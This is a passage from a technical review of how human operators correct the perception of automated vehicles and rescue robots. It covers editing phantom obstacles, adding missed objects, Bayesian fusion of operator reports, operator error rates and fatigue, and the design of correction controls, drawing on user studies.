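A disengagement is an event in which the automated driving system switches off. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of reports that companies filed in California, covering December 2020 to November 2021. The analysis attributes 708 of 2,629 disengagements (27%) to object detection. This includes every kind of detection fault, so false obstacles account for at most that share, and probably a good deal less. Other analyses of the Californian reports divide the causes differently.

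Brecht and colleagues then asked eight experts from companies and universities to rank six ways of helping a stopped vehicle. Three were forms of remote driving: direct control, shared control (where software overrides dangerous steering) and sending the vehicle a trajectory to follow. In the others, the vehicle kept driving itself and the operator set waypoints, chose among suggested paths or modified its perception. The rank of perception modification swung from first to last:

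| Why the vehicle has stopped | Rank out of six |
|---|---|
| Bad weather has caused a false detection in a one-way street | 1 |
| Cones at an unmapped construction site mark out new lanes | 6 |
| A badly parked car stands at a junction, and the vehicle keeps giving way to it | 1 |
| A double-parked car blocks the lane, beside a solid centre line | Joint 1 |
| Oncoming traffic is heavy, and the vehicle won't use a gap to turn left | 6 |

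The method was built for cases like the false detection. In the left-turn case, the vehicle has seen the road and the traffic correctly, and the experts could not say which part of its perception an operator should change. Half of them thought the method could not solve the case. The construction site does involve a perception fault, but clearing one patch of ground would hardly help because the operator would have to describe a whole new road layout.

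At the junction, the object is real but needs a different label. A planner treats a car with a driver as something that may move off at any moment, so it waits. If the operator marks the car as a static object, the planner no longer has to give way to it. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), a study of a remote assistance interface, describes an operator selecting an object and marking it as free space, static or dynamic, or attaching further information to it.

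People can use such labels without much training. In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml showed 18 participants films of six real traffic situations in which a vehicle supposedly needed help. Participants answered by choosing one of the three labels, drawing a trajectory or placing waypoints. Labels took 28 seconds on average, trajectories 34 and waypoints 36, though the differences were not statistically significant. No vehicle acted on the answers, so the study did not measure how often the chosen label would have got a vehicle moving again.

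Unlike the other cases in the table, the double-parked car involves no perception error. The vehicle has correctly read the centre line as solid, and it needs permission to cross the line to get past. An operator could presumably give that permission by marking the opposite lane as drivable, which may be why the experts ranked the method so highly. But this would be an order presented as a correction, and it would make the vehicle's description of the road less accurate.

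A cleaner solution is to change the planner's rules rather than its model of the world. *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (Le Large, Brecht and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the operator adjusts the planner's constraints so that it can produce paths outside the conditions the vehicle was designed for. The researchers added it to an existing driving system without modifying the original software and demonstrated it in two simulated cases. Keeping rule changes separate from corrections to perception also makes it easier to find out afterwards whether an operator misjudged the scene or knowingly relaxed a rule.

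The workshop rankings deserve some caution. The experts watched videos and heard the methods explained without operating anything, and each may have imagined perception modification a little differently. The workshop also took place at the Munich institute where Feiler and Diermeyer had developed the method. Still, the experts ranked it last for controllability, meaning the operator's ability to judge how critical a situation is and take effective countermeasures, though they put it first for speed, mental demand and resistance to network trouble. Shared control came first overall because it suited the widest range of stoppages.

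Under shared control, however, if the software mistakes the steam for an obstacle, it will override an operator who tries to steer through it, because it expects a collision. Brecht and colleagues conclude that an operator using shared control must also be able to correct or overrule the vehicle's perception. Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles*, likewise treat perception modification as a complement to shared control, waypoints and suggested paths, all of which rely on a working perception system. A control centre would probably need an editing tool even if its operators mostly used other methods.

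Majstorović and colleagues found only one publication on perception modification, the 2021 paper, but they also mention a video in which the robotaxi company Zoox presents its vision of the idea on the streets of San Francisco. Brecht and colleagues leave open how long an operator's edit should last and which parts of the vehicle's model of the world an operator should be able to edit, though they mention the road map and the predicted movements of other road users as candidates. The Munich group has since extended the method and presented a proof of concept in *How to Assist the Perception of Automated Vehicles Remotely* (Kerbl and Diermeyer, 2026).

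### Pointing out an object to a robot arm

The idea of helping a robot by correcting its perception is older than its use in cars. Feiler and Diermeyer trace it to a 2011 system by Benjamin Pitzer and colleagues, who called their approach "perceptual shared autonomy". Their robot picked up objects and moved them elsewhere. When it could not find an object, a person selected the object on a monitor, and the robot picked it up without further help.

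Here the person adds something the robot has missed, whereas the car's operator removes something. The correction reaches the decision similarly in both cases, because the person changes one item of information and the machine does its own planning. The virtual hose that Johnson and colleagues built for their humanoid robot also works this way.

The consequences of a mistake differ between a robot arm and a car, though. An arm shown the wrong object will probably pick it up, and the person can see this and try again, whereas a car told to ignore a parcel will drive into it. The safeguards in perception modification, including its separate review state and walking pace, would be excessive for many jobs on a workbench.

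### Edits that move the rest of the map

Clearing a polygon affects one patch of road for a few seconds. Correcting a map can move everything on it.

In simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM, a robot builds a map while working out its own position on it. Small errors in its estimated movement add up, so after a long loop through the market, the robot may draw the wall it started from a second time, a metre away from the first. Someone looking at the map can tell that the two lines are the same wall. Samer Nashed and Joydeep Biswas designed *Human-in-the-Loop SLAM* (2018), or HitL-SLAM, to use that knowledge.

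The software stores the robot's journey as a pose graph. Each pose is an estimate of where the robot was at one moment, and each link records how far the robot appears to have moved between two poses. To make a correction, the operator marks two lines by hand and states how they are related, for example that they are parallel or are the same wall. Because the marks are imprecise, the software first infers which laser readings the operator meant. It then adds a link between the poses from which the robot took those readings, spreads the correction back along the route and recalculates the whole graph so that all the links, including the new one, fit together as well as possible.

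A simplified example in one dimension shows how the correction spreads. Say that ten equally uncertain links join the start of the loop to its end, and that the end is one metre out. If the software treated the operator's statement as exact, it would change every link by 10 centimetres. The first pose after the start would move by 10 centimetres, the second by 20 and the last by the full metre. If it instead gave the statement the same weight as one of the robot's own measurements, it would minimise

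10*d*² + (1 − 10*d*)²

where *d* is the change to each link in metres. The minimum is at *d* = 1/11, or about 9 centimetres. The last pose would move by 91 centimetres and a gap of 9 would remain, because the software now allows for the possibility that the operator is slightly wrong.

Anything the robot mapped from those poses moves with them. If the software attaches casualty markers to poses, a single statement about a wall could shift a dozen markers the operator never touched, most of them to better positions. But an operator who confused two similar walls would distort the whole loop in the same way. A preview is therefore at least as useful here as it is for a car, and it has to show the entire map because the damage may be on the other side of the market.

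Some operator statements give only part of the geometry. "These walls are parallel" gives the angle between the walls but not the distance, so the software has to take the angle from the operator and rely on the robot's measurements for the rest.

A scene graph stores objects as nodes and the relations between them as links, so a correction spreads according to how objects are related rather than how close they are. Suppose the graph records that a casualty is beside a stall, but the "casualty" is a coat and the operator changes its label to "clothing". The link should remain because the coat is still beside the stall, but a task such as "bring a stretcher to the stall" should be cancelled. The software can identify which tasks to cancel only if it has recorded that they depended on the label. Otherwise, the robot will keep taking the stretcher to the stall even after the graph has been corrected.

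### Systems with nothing to edit

All of these methods need a stored item that a person can change, and a planner that reads that item. An end-to-end driving network may have neither. Whatever makes it brake for steam is spread over many thousands of internal values that also encode the road, the weather and the other traffic.

Some of these networks also produce a list of objects, for training or for display. Deleting the steam from that list clears it from the operator's screen, but it changes the driving only if the part of the network that chooses the path takes the list as input. A buyer can't tell this from the interface, but can test it by deleting an object and seeing whether the planned path changes.

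In 2022, Feiler described modular systems as still the more common design, partly because end-to-end systems are hard to validate. Two years later, Brecht and colleagues noted growing interest in end-to-end driving, but they knew of no remote-operation method designed for it and assumed a modular vehicle in their own rankings.

An operator can always bypass such a network by driving the car directly, but this brings back the workload and connection problems that remote assistance was supposed to avoid. Painting the steam out of the camera image before the network receives it would be closer to a correction. But the network was probably never trained on images with a painted patch, and the patch could itself affect the driving.

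If a robot's model accepts language as well as images, the operator can also type that the steam is harmless or that the thing by the stall is a coat. Typing is quick and can express things that a polygon can't, but it lacks most of the safeguards that Feiler and Diermeyer built in. The model has to work out which object the sentence refers to, and it may give the sentence less weight than the image. A typed sentence also has no natural expiry, whereas a polygon expires once the car has driven over the detection. Designers could restore some of the protection by having the model mark the object it has matched to the sentence and show the robot's new path before the robot moves. The operator could then see if the model had picked the wrong object, but would still have to guess whether it will apply the hint to the next cloud of steam.

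## How can an operator add something the robot missed?

An operator can see a phantom obstacle on the screen before deleting it. But an object the robot missed, like the person under the tarpaulin, has no box or marker, so the operator has to spot it unaided, often in a moving picture and while doing other work. Team MARBLE's operator spotted some of these objects in the DARPA final and overlooked others.

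The operator then has to mark where the person is. Like a detector's box, a click on a camera image gives only a direction. If lidar can't supply the distance, the software can assume the ground is level and calculate where the line of sight meets it. If the camera is half a metre above the ground and the person is ten metres away, the line of sight slopes down by less than three degrees. Clicking one degree too high or too low would then put the marker about 15 or 7 metres away, respectively. For a drone hovering 30 metres overhead, the same error moves the marker by only half a metre. A ground robot's interface should therefore show the new marker on the map at once, so the operator can drag it to the right place.

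The software also has less information about an object the operator adds than about one it detected itself. Its tracker can't follow a person the detector misses. If the detector later picks up that person from another angle, the software has to match the two entries, or rescuers will look for two casualties. A detector also gives every box a confidence score, whereas a click doesn't record how certain the operator is.

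### Overwriting the robot's belief, or adding to it

The simplest design stores the operator's addition as a fact. Team CERBERUS's click on the video and the virtual hose in the humanoid robot's interface both worked this way. This amounts to setting the probability that the object is there to 1, which no later observation can lower under the usual rules for updating probabilities. That does little harm if someone will soon check the result, as the contest's judges did.

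The alternative is to treat the operator's report as one more uncertain observation, like a reading from a sensor. If *C* means that a room holds a casualty and *R* that the operator reports one, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a casualty after the report:

P(*C* | *R*) = P(*R* | *C*) P(*C*) / [P(*R* | *C*) P(*C*) + P(*R* | not *C*) P(not *C*)]

Suppose that before anyone looks, the probability that a casualty is in a particular room is 0.05. From past exercises, the team knows that this operator reports a casualty in 80% of rooms that hold one and in 10% of rooms that do not. After one report, the probability is

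(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 0.30

This figure is low because most rooms are empty, even though the operator is usually right. Of 1,000 such rooms, 50 hold a casualty, and the operator reports 40 of them. The operator also reports a casualty in 95 of the 950 empty rooms, so only 40 of the 135 reports are correct.

The same calculation is shorter in odds. The operator is eight times as likely to report a casualty when there is one as when there isn't, so a report multiplies the odds by eight, from 1:19 to 8:19. Software that stores log-odds adds log 8, or about 2.08, just as it would add a sensor reading. If the operator looks and reports nothing, the probability falls from 0.05 to about 0.01.

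Overwriting the robot's estimate with the operator's report means assuming that the operator never reports a casualty in an empty room. With more realistic error rates, the team can match its response to the probability that someone is there. A 30% chance of a casualty easily justifies sending a robot for a closer look, though a team with few medics might want more evidence before sending them into an unstable building.

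### Reports in words

Operators rarely think in coordinates, and "near the stall" doesn't correspond to one point on a map. Researchers at Cornell University worked out how a robot could use such phrases. Ahmed, Sample and colleagues (2011), in *Categorical Soft Data Fusion via Variational Bayesian Importance Sampling*, represent each phrase by the probability that a person would choose it if the object were at position *x*. For phrase *j*, they use a softmax function:

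P(*j* | *x*) = exp(*w*ⱼ·*x* + *b*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*w*ₖ·*x* + *b*ₖ)

The sum runs over all the available phrases. The weights *w* and *b* determine where and how gradually one phrase gives way to the next, for example from "next to" to "near". Ahmed, Sample and Campbell (2013), in *Bayesian Multicategorical Soft Data Fusion for Human-Robot Collaboration*, argue that functions of this kind can represent such reports in general.

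Even a vague phrase can be quite informative. In one of the group's examples, a robot estimates that an object is about 1.5 metres west of a landmark, with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The report "near west" moves the estimate to 3.4 metres west and roughly halves the standard deviation.

Another example is closer to the problem of a missed object, because the person's report contradicts the robot's belief. The robot believes the object is about 9 metres west of the landmark, and the person reports "near east". The correct estimate is then 2.1 metres east. A common shortcut draws sample positions from the robot's existing belief and reweights them. It gives 0.3 metres west, with half the correct standard deviation, because hardly any samples lie where the person says the object is. The Cornell method first finds roughly where the new estimate should be and draws its samples there, which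 gives 2.2 metres east. A designer who tests only reports that agree with the robot could easily miss the shortcut's failure.

Ahmed and colleagues used the method in a robot's search for five traffic cones hidden behind walls in an indoor area of 5 by 10.5 metres. The robot's camera could detect a cone only within a metre. One person sat at a computer, unable to see most of the area directly, and watched the robot's camera images and a map of where the robot estimated the cones to be. The person did not steer the robot but composed reports by choosing "something" or "nothing", a preposition and a location from menus. After each report, the robot updated its estimates and headed for the most likely spot.

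In later experiments by the group, 16 people took this role. Their reports alone could locate cones well outside the robot's field of view to within a metre. Many also used reports to keep the robot from wandering off when its detector missed a cone. The results are encouraging for adding missed objects, but the area was small and fully mapped, and the menus already had names for everything in it.

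A real market might have two stalls, so "beside the stall" could refer to either. *Probabilistic Semantic Data Association for Collaborative Human-Robot Sensing* (2021) addresses ambiguous or mistaken references, where the software has to weigh which object the operator means. *Spatial Language Likelihood Grounding Network for Bayesian Fusion of Human-Robot Observations* (2025) goes beyond fixed menus by using a neural network to relate spatial language to probabilities.

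### Sketching a place the robot has no name for

An operator can also extend the menu by drawing on the map. *HARPS* (Burks, Ray and colleagues, 2021) describes a system called Human-Assisted Robotic Planning and Sensing, in which the operator outlines an area and labels it, for example "pond". The software reduces the outline to a simple polygon (in one case from 661 points to four corners) and generates phrases such as "near" and "north of", each with its own softmax function. The operator can then report that the target is, or is not, north of the pond.

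The robot can also ask the operator about the pond. Its planner looks ahead at possible flights and questions and estimates how much each would help. A capture earns 100 points, and each question loses one point as a small penalty for the interruption.

Burks and colleagues tested HARPS with 36 people, two of them professional drone operators and three active in search and rescue. In a simulated area one kilometre square, a drone had up to 15 minutes to catch a target that could drive along roads or walk. Participants watched seven cameras spread across the area. Each participant completed three runs, one in each role. The drone made another 40 runs alone.

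| Operator's role | Targets caught |
|---|---|
| None | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| Answers the drone's questions | 28 of 36 (77.8%) |
| Volunteers reports | 32 of 36 (88.9%) |
| Does both | 35 of 36 (97.2%) |

(The article also gives 45.5% for the drone alone, but 40 runs can't produce that figure.)

Operators clearly helped, but some of the gain comes from seven cameras that they could use and the drone could not. The experiment also had no condition in which the operator simply put a marker on the map, so it can't show whether treating operators' reports as uncertain works better than overwriting.

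In one run, a participant reported that the target was inside an area when it was outside. The drone flew in that general direction and asked more questions, and the answers led it to the target. If the software had stored the first report as a fact, there would have been no reason for the drone to ask more.

Participants could say only that the target "is" or "is not" somewhere, and Burks and colleagues suggest adding "probably". In the casualty example, suppose the operator labels each report "sure" or "possible". The operator gives a "sure" report in 50% of rooms with a casualty and 2% of empty rooms, and a "possible" report in 30% and 8%. The totals are still 80% and 10%, but a "sure" report raises the probability of a casualty to 0.57 and a "possible" one only to 0.16. The team can then send help sooner to a room with a "sure" report. This works only if the operator uses the two words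 consistently.

Drawing more areas did not always help. Three of the four runs with the most sketches failed; participants had drawn 11, 13 and 14 areas in them. Each new area gives the planner more questions to consider, and in these runs the drone planned badly, for example by repeating routes.

### Combining a person's labels with a detector's

HARPS needs operators who have time to compose reports. At the US Army Research Laboratory, Marathe, Files and colleagues (2017) tested a much faster input, a single button press. In the experiments they describe in *Heterogeneous Systems for Information-Variable Environments (HIVE)*, people watched five office images a second and pressed a button when they saw a target, such as a chair or a door. The researchers also used three classifiers to estimate from the viewers' brain signals whether each image held a target. They then combined the button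 presses and these estimates with the output of four object detectors.

They did this with Dynamic Belief Fusion, which Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Dynamic Belief Fusion for Object Detection*. The method divides each source's belief between "target", "not a target" and "could be either". The share for "target" is the source's precision at a given score, meaning the proportion of its detections on earlier test images that were right. The share for "could be either" depends on how far the source falls short of a theoretical best detector.

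A rule devised by Arthur Dempster then combines the sources. Suppose a detector assigns 0.4 to "target", 0.1 to "not a target" and 0.5 to "could be either", and the button press assigns 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The software multiplies every pair of shares. "Target" receives the pairs where both sources say "target" or where one does and the other is undecided:

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.66

The pairs that contradict each other add up to 0.10. The software discards them and rescales the rest, so the combined belief in "target" is 0.66 / 0.90, or about 0.73.

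Marathe and colleagues measured the results by mean average precision, which summarises how well a system ranks true detections above false ones, with 1 as a perfect score. These are averages over five participants:

| Sources combined | Bayesian fusion | Dynamic Belief Fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Four detectors | 0.263 | 0.309 |
| Detectors and button presses | 0.284 | 0.322 |
| Detectors, presses and the best brain-signal classifier | 0.284 | 0.324 |
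| Detectors, presses and all three brain-signal classifiers | 0.284 | 0.303 |

The human input added at most 0.021, while changing the method added 0.046 for the detectors alone. The detectors were weak even for 2017, so the gain might well be different with current detectors.

The button press also indicated only that an image held a target, not where the target was. The software could use it to raise or lower the scores of boxes that the detectors had already drawn, but not to create a box around a chair that all four detectors had missed. Even when Marathe and colleagues simulated a person who never made a mistake about which images held targets, the score reached only 0.385. They suggest tracking people's eyes to find out what they were looking at. For the person under the tarpaulin, a click on the right spot would be more useful than a button press, even if it took longer.

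In a further experiment with 15 people and a partly different set of detectors, adding the human input made Bayesian fusion worse than the detectors alone in all four tasks, whereas Dynamic Belief Fusion improved. *DBF* (2022), a later account of the method, attributes the method's advantage over Bayesian fusion to the undecided state. But Bayes' rule can also handle an uninformative source, since a report that is equally likely with or without a target leaves the probability unchanged. The fault may instead lie in applying the rule as if all the sources were independent, when the three classifiers read the same brain signals and the button press came from the same person looking at the same image. Dempster's rule also assumes independence, which may be why the score fell when all three classifiers were included.

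### Adding a missing link to a map

A robot can also fail to detect that it has returned to a place it has already mapped. It then misses a link between two parts of its route, like the links that operators add in HitL-SLAM.

Marathe and colleagues tested whether people without training could tell when a robot had returned to a place. They showed 21 participants pairs of short video clips that a ground robot had recorded at a military training site, and asked whether both clips included the same place. The robot sometimes faced a different way the second time. Participants would rate a matching pair above a non-matching one about 87% of the time. FAB-MAP 2.0, a standard place-recognition program, would do so 74% of the time when trained on images of the site and 64% of the time without that training.

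The comparison is somewhat biased in people's favour. FAB-MAP was designed for a different version of the task, a real robot could also use lidar and its own record of its movements, and software has had almost a decade to improve since then. More importantly, half of the test pairs matched. Far fewer would match for an exploring robot, so the same error rates would make a larger share of the links false. A false link can distort a whole loop of the map, and the researchers did not test whether the participants' answers would have made the map more accurate. It would be safer to treat people's judgements as suggestions that the software checks against lidar before it changes the map.

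### Do the operator's error rates stay known?

The probability of 0.30 in the casualty example depends heavily on how often the operator reports casualties in empty rooms. If the true rate is 5% instead of 10%, the probability after a report is 0.46, and if it is 20%, the probability is 0.17. A few exercises aren't enough to estimate such rates precisely. An operator who finds eight of ten staged casualties could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 45% to 97%.

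*Closed-loop Bayesian Semantic Data Fusion for Collaborative Human-Autonomy Target Search* (2018) describes using calibration data to learn how people use phrases. A team could collect this data by asking operators to describe objects in known positions. The software can also learn during the search. In one experiment by Ahmed, Campbell and others, six people looked for a key chain buried on a campus lawn and sketched where they thought it was or wasn't. The software estimated each person's false alarm rate along with the key chain's position, and gave less weight to people who had marked many wrong areas.

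HARPS assumed the same fixed accuracy for every operator. In simulations, Burks and colleagues found that a wrong assumption did little harm, and that underestimating accuracy worked slightly better than overestimating it. However, their simulated operators made mistakes at random, while real people can give wrong reports on purpose. One participant gave a false location to draw the drone away from a town it kept searching. Truthfully reporting that the target was not in the town would have worked as well. An operator who wants to steer the robot needs a separate control, or the software will treat attempts to steer it as observations.

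### Counting the same evidence twice

After the first report in the casualty example, the operator looks at the same image again and makes a second report. If the software treats the second report as independent of the first, it multiplies the odds by eight again, and the probability rises from 0.30 to 0.77. But anything that misled the operator the first time, such as a coat on the floor, is still in the image. If the operator would repeat 95% of correct reports and 90% of false ones, the second report should raise the probability only to 0.31. A report from someone else who had seen the room from another side, and had not heard about the first report, could justify a probability close to 0.77.

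The robot's display can cause the same error. If the software raises the probability because of a detection, and the operator then sees the detection box and agrees, both judgements rest on the same image. The box also draws the operator's attention to that spot. HARPS assumes that the operator's reports and the drone's sensor are independent once the target's position is given, yet its operators could watch the drone's camera. The Cornell operator could see the robot's camera images and its map of beliefs, and might have reported "something" in places the map already showed as likely. Software can limit the problem by storing the image behind each report, counting each image once, and using separate error rates for reports the robot prompted.

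Counting the same evidence repeatedly can also erase a correct addition. Suppose the robot drives to the room after the operator's first report. At close range, its detector finds 70% of casualties and gives a false alarm in 5% of empty rooms. If it finds nothing, the probability of a casualty correctly falls from 0.30 to 0.12. But if the robot stands still and the software counts ten such frames as ten independent looks, the probability falls to about four in a million. A person half buried in rubble may be equally hard to detect in every frame, which is why the robot needed the operator's help. The Cornell robot took in a "no detection" reading twice a second, so ten readings took five seconds. It was usually moving, which gave it slightly different views, but a safer rule would count another failed detection only when the view has changed substantially.

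### Tired operators

An operator's error rates measured in a morning exercise may not hold at the end of a night shift. If fatigue lowers the operator's detection rate to 60% and doubles the false-report rate to 20%, a report should raise the probability in the casualty example to only 0.14, but software still using the morning rates would raise it to 0.30.

There is little evidence on whether an operator's error rates stay steady during a long search. Marathe and colleagues found no change in performance over the 208 pairs of clips in the mapping experiment, but they say fatigue, boredom and heavy workload can substantially impair human perception. In one of the image-labelling experiments, they took their test images from the end of each ten-minute block and assumed, without testing it, that performance had settled by then. Neither experiment was nearly as long as a search that lasts all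 night. During a search, a team could insert images with known contents among the live ones and use the operator's answers to update the error rates, though every test image takes time away from the search.

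## Which editing controls work, and who should start a correction?

How quickly an operator tires depends partly on how much work each correction takes. Pressing a key to reject the false casualty by the stall takes a moment. Typing "that's a coat, and there's someone under the tarpaulin" takes much longer but gives the robot far more information.

Information theory offers a rough way to compare what different controls can express. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers are equally likely, and a choice among *N* equally likely options carries log₂ *N* bits. Suppose that the market map measures 64 by 64 metres, in one-metre cells, and that the interface offers 16 labels:

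| Control | What the operator enters | Most it can carry | What the robot still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Whether the report is right | 1 bit | What the object is instead |
| Marking the error | Whether the label, position and size are each wrong | 3 bits | The right values |
| Replacing a label | One of 16 classes | 4 bits | Whether the position is right |
| Placing a marker | One cell on the map | 12 bits | What is there |
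| Drawing a box | Two opposite corners | About 22 bits | What is inside |
| Free text | A sentence | No fixed limit | Which object the sentence refers to, unless the software can work it out |

These are upper limits. If nine in ten reports are right, a yes-or-no verdict gives only about half a bit of information on average, because the operator mostly confirms what the software already assumed. Extra precision is also wasted if nobody needs it. Medics, for example, need to know where a casualty is, but not the exact dimensions of a box around the person. Editing such a box also takes effort. In *LabelAny3D* (2026), which describes a tool for labelling objects in photographs, annotators adjust the edges, corners and centre of each 3D box in three separate views.

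Controls that only act on existing items have a more serious limit, which is that they can't add missing ones. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) corrected the labels on 97 images from KITTI, a standard driving dataset. It removed 41 of the 566 original boxes, adjusted most of the others and added 430. A reviewer with only "yes" and "no" buttons could have rejected the 41 but not added the 430. Nearly all of the added boxes were for cars, mostly ones that were partly hidden, far away or cut off by the edge of the image.

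*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) partly avoids this problem by turning additions into yes-or-no questions. A detector proposes objects missing from the existing labels, and a reviewer looks at a small crop of each and says whether it shows a real person, so the reviewer doesn't have to search every image in full. A search robot could present its low-scoring detections in the same way, but if the detector never drew a box around the person under the tarpaulin, the reviewer would still need a separate "add" control to mark them.

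### Four ways to correct a description

*Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these controls against each other. Participants reviewed written descriptions of short videos and did not supervise robots. The study recruited 149 people, with a median age of about 20, who took part online for extra credit. The researchers excluded 13, mainly for low-quality answers, which left 31 to 35 people per method.

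Each participant had 30 minutes to review descriptions of up to 100 clips. Half of the descriptions were correct, 25% had one error, 15% had two and 10% were completely wrong. One description read "Person carries bags of books up the stairs" when the person was carrying paper towels. Depending on their group, participants answered yes or no, selected the wrong words, selected and replaced them, or typed whatever they liked.

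Shahriari and colleagues measured time in seconds per component of the description, such as its subject, action, object or place, and adjusted for clip length. Yes/no answers were fastest, followed by marking the wrong words. Replacing words and free text were slowest, with no significant difference between them overall. The gaps were very large, with an effect size of 4.8 between yes/no answers and free text (researchers conventionally call 0.8 large). Participants sped up with every method, mostly after the first 25 clips, and by the last 25 they were faster with free text than with replacing words.

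The quality score was the share of components that a participant handled correctly. Free text scored highest overall, and the other three methods did not differ significantly. But in the last quarter of the session, the free-text score fell sharply, below that of marking and replacing words. Participants had apparently become faster partly by writing less or taking less care. If typing loses its advantage within half an hour, it is a poor choice as the main control for an all-night search.

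The scoring somewhat favours free text, because correct extra details could raise a typed answer above the normal maximum of 1, while a yes/no answer could score only 0 or 1. A "no" earned full marks even if the participant had objected to the wrong word. The main analysis leaves out the descriptions that were already correct. The researchers found the same trends when they included them, but they don't report how often participants "corrected" one, a mistake that could remove a real casualty from a robot's map.

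They then used the feedback to retrain two vision-language models, which process video and text together. The models had to judge whether a description matched its clip:

| Feedback used | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes/no | 80% | 65% |
| Marking wrong words | 80% | 57% |
| Replacing words | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

Yes/no answers produced most of the improvement for the least effort. Marking which words were wrong took longer and helped no more, so a designer who wants more than a yes/no answer should probably ask for the right label as well.

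The smaller differences in the table are weak evidence. The researchers trained on 80 clips and tested on only ten, so the gap between replacing words and free text on the first model amounts to less than one clip. The prompts included the person's feedback as well as the description, so some of the gain may come from the models reading the person's verdict rather than learning to judge videos.

Shahriari and colleagues also tested whether a language model could spare people from typing full sentences by expanding their short answers. When people had replaced words, this raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 68% to 82%. But when they had answered yes or no, accuracy fell from 65% to 26%, because the language model had to invent the missing details. A robot interface would run the same risk if its software turned a click on "not a casualty" into the label "rock".

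If a robot mistakes a coat for a casualty during a mission, the operator can clear the false casualty by rejecting it, but has to relabel the object to keep a record of the coat. A sensible interface would therefore have single keys for "accept" and "reject", a short menu of labels for objects worth keeping, and a text box for anything the menu doesn't cover.

### Controls designed for vehicles and robots

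Menu labels should match what the planner can use. The tablet interface in *Guiding, not Driving* offers the labels "free space", "static" and "dynamic", which the planner uses to determine whether it can drive there and whether the object might move. The operator can also add details, for example that the object ahead is a flying plastic bag and not a falling rock.

Fourteen people with experience of remotely operated vehicles tried this interface, and all but one thought guiding a vehicle with high-level commands was realistic and desirable. However, they were clicking through 175 prepared screens and could press only predefined spots, so the test does not show whether they would choose the right label under pressure.

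The robot in *Show, Don't Tell* sorts toys that people have built from construction kits, and sometimes confuses one toy with another. If its map holds two candidates for the same toy, the software picks the one with the higher score:

score = segmentation score + 0.02 × (number of sightings − 1)

The segmentation score measures the software's confidence in the object's outline. Suppose the right toy has a segmentation score of 0.90, and three sightings by the robot bring its total to 0.94. A wrong object with a score of 0.60 will overtake it after 19 sightings, with a total of 0.96. If the operator locks the right toy, it keeps its place regardless of the scores until the operator unlocks it.

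Making the robot forget an object clears a false entry, but the detector keeps running and may repeat the error from the same angle. If the robot has already found the right object, locking that object is therefore better protection. The developers added both controls because the robot sometimes needed them, and did not run a user study of either.

Typed corrections can have side effects that locking a single item avoids. For example, "That's not a person" might change one marker or every marker in view. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants typed corrections to a simulated robot, then rated whether the robot had also changed parts of the task they wanted to keep. Tests of editing controls for perception should include a similar question.

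### Waiting for the robot to ask

If only the operator can start a correction, someone has to watch the robot all the time. A ten-person user study in *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) compared this arrangement with one in which the robots request help. Participants played a memory card game between the robots' requests, but when they had to decide for themselves when to intervene, the researchers told them to monitor all the robots continuously.

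People also differ in when they step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people (11 novices, 11 with intermediate experience and 5 experienced) supervise a simulated robot in four tunnels, using software from Team CSIRO Data61. In each tunnel, they could intervene once by giving the robot a waypoint to drive to. Until they intervened, everyone saw the same recorded run, so the researchers could compare the time of each intervention with the time when the robot had been stuck for ten seconds.

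Novices' help did not significantly increase the area the robot explored. They stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to recover and did improve on its performance. The novices who rated their confidence averaged 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced operators' 6.8, so a novice's confidence is a poor guide to when to intervene.

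Afterwards, 25 of the 27 participants said they would help if the robot asked, and the other two had no preference. Most also preferred the robot to start the exchange. This seemed especially common among novices, though expertise had no statistically significant effect on the answers. But participants did not have this option in the tunnels, where they had to decide for themselves when to help, so the study can't show whether requests would have improved the novices' timing.

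Placing a waypoint also differs from correcting perception in how easily software can detect the need for it. A robot's software can easily detect that the robot has stopped making progress and request help. A coat that the detector confidently labels as a casualty produces no such signal. Designers can add simple checks that catch some of these errors, such as asking for help when a label keeps changing between frames or when lidar measures a "casualty" only 50 centimetres long. Other errors will pass every check, so the operator still needs a way to correct the robot without being asked.

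Several systems let both the robot and the operator start corrections. The toy-sorting robot sweeps the area up to twice and then asks whether the operator wants to drive it to any objects it has not found, but the operator can lock or unlock labels at any time during the search. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), participants responded to alerts about a real robot's exploration while also accepting or rejecting its detections with the keyboard. Combining the two makes sense because the robot can only send alerts about problems it can measure, and routine review can catch wrong labels it would miss.

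A system can let both the robot and the operator start corrections, yet make it much harder for one than the other. *Hector UI* (Fabian and von Stryk, 2023) describes an interface for rescue robots in which the robot can ask the operator to confirm a possible victim during an autonomous mission. But the operator has to halt the mission to change the robot's behaviour in a way that the current autonomous routine doesn't support. An operator may well put up with a small error if correcting it means stopping the search.

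### An alert that reduced interventions

Alerts can also discourage people from stepping in. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, asked 24 people to monitor three, five, seven or nine simulated automated vehicles in 15-minute trials. They had to spot stuck vehicles and assign them to another operator. Each video had a coloured border, a timer showing how long the vehicle had been stationary, and a text message giving the reason. The border normally turned amber when a vehicle had been stationary for ten seconds, and red if the vehicle's system could not determine whether it would be able to move.

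In each trial, Bogg and Birrell left out the amber alert for one vehicle's final stop. Participants intervened more often without the alert, both in situations designed to call for help and when the vehicle was only waiting. The researchers had expected them to miss more vehicles that needed help. So the alert reduced unnecessary interventions, but also some that might have been useful.

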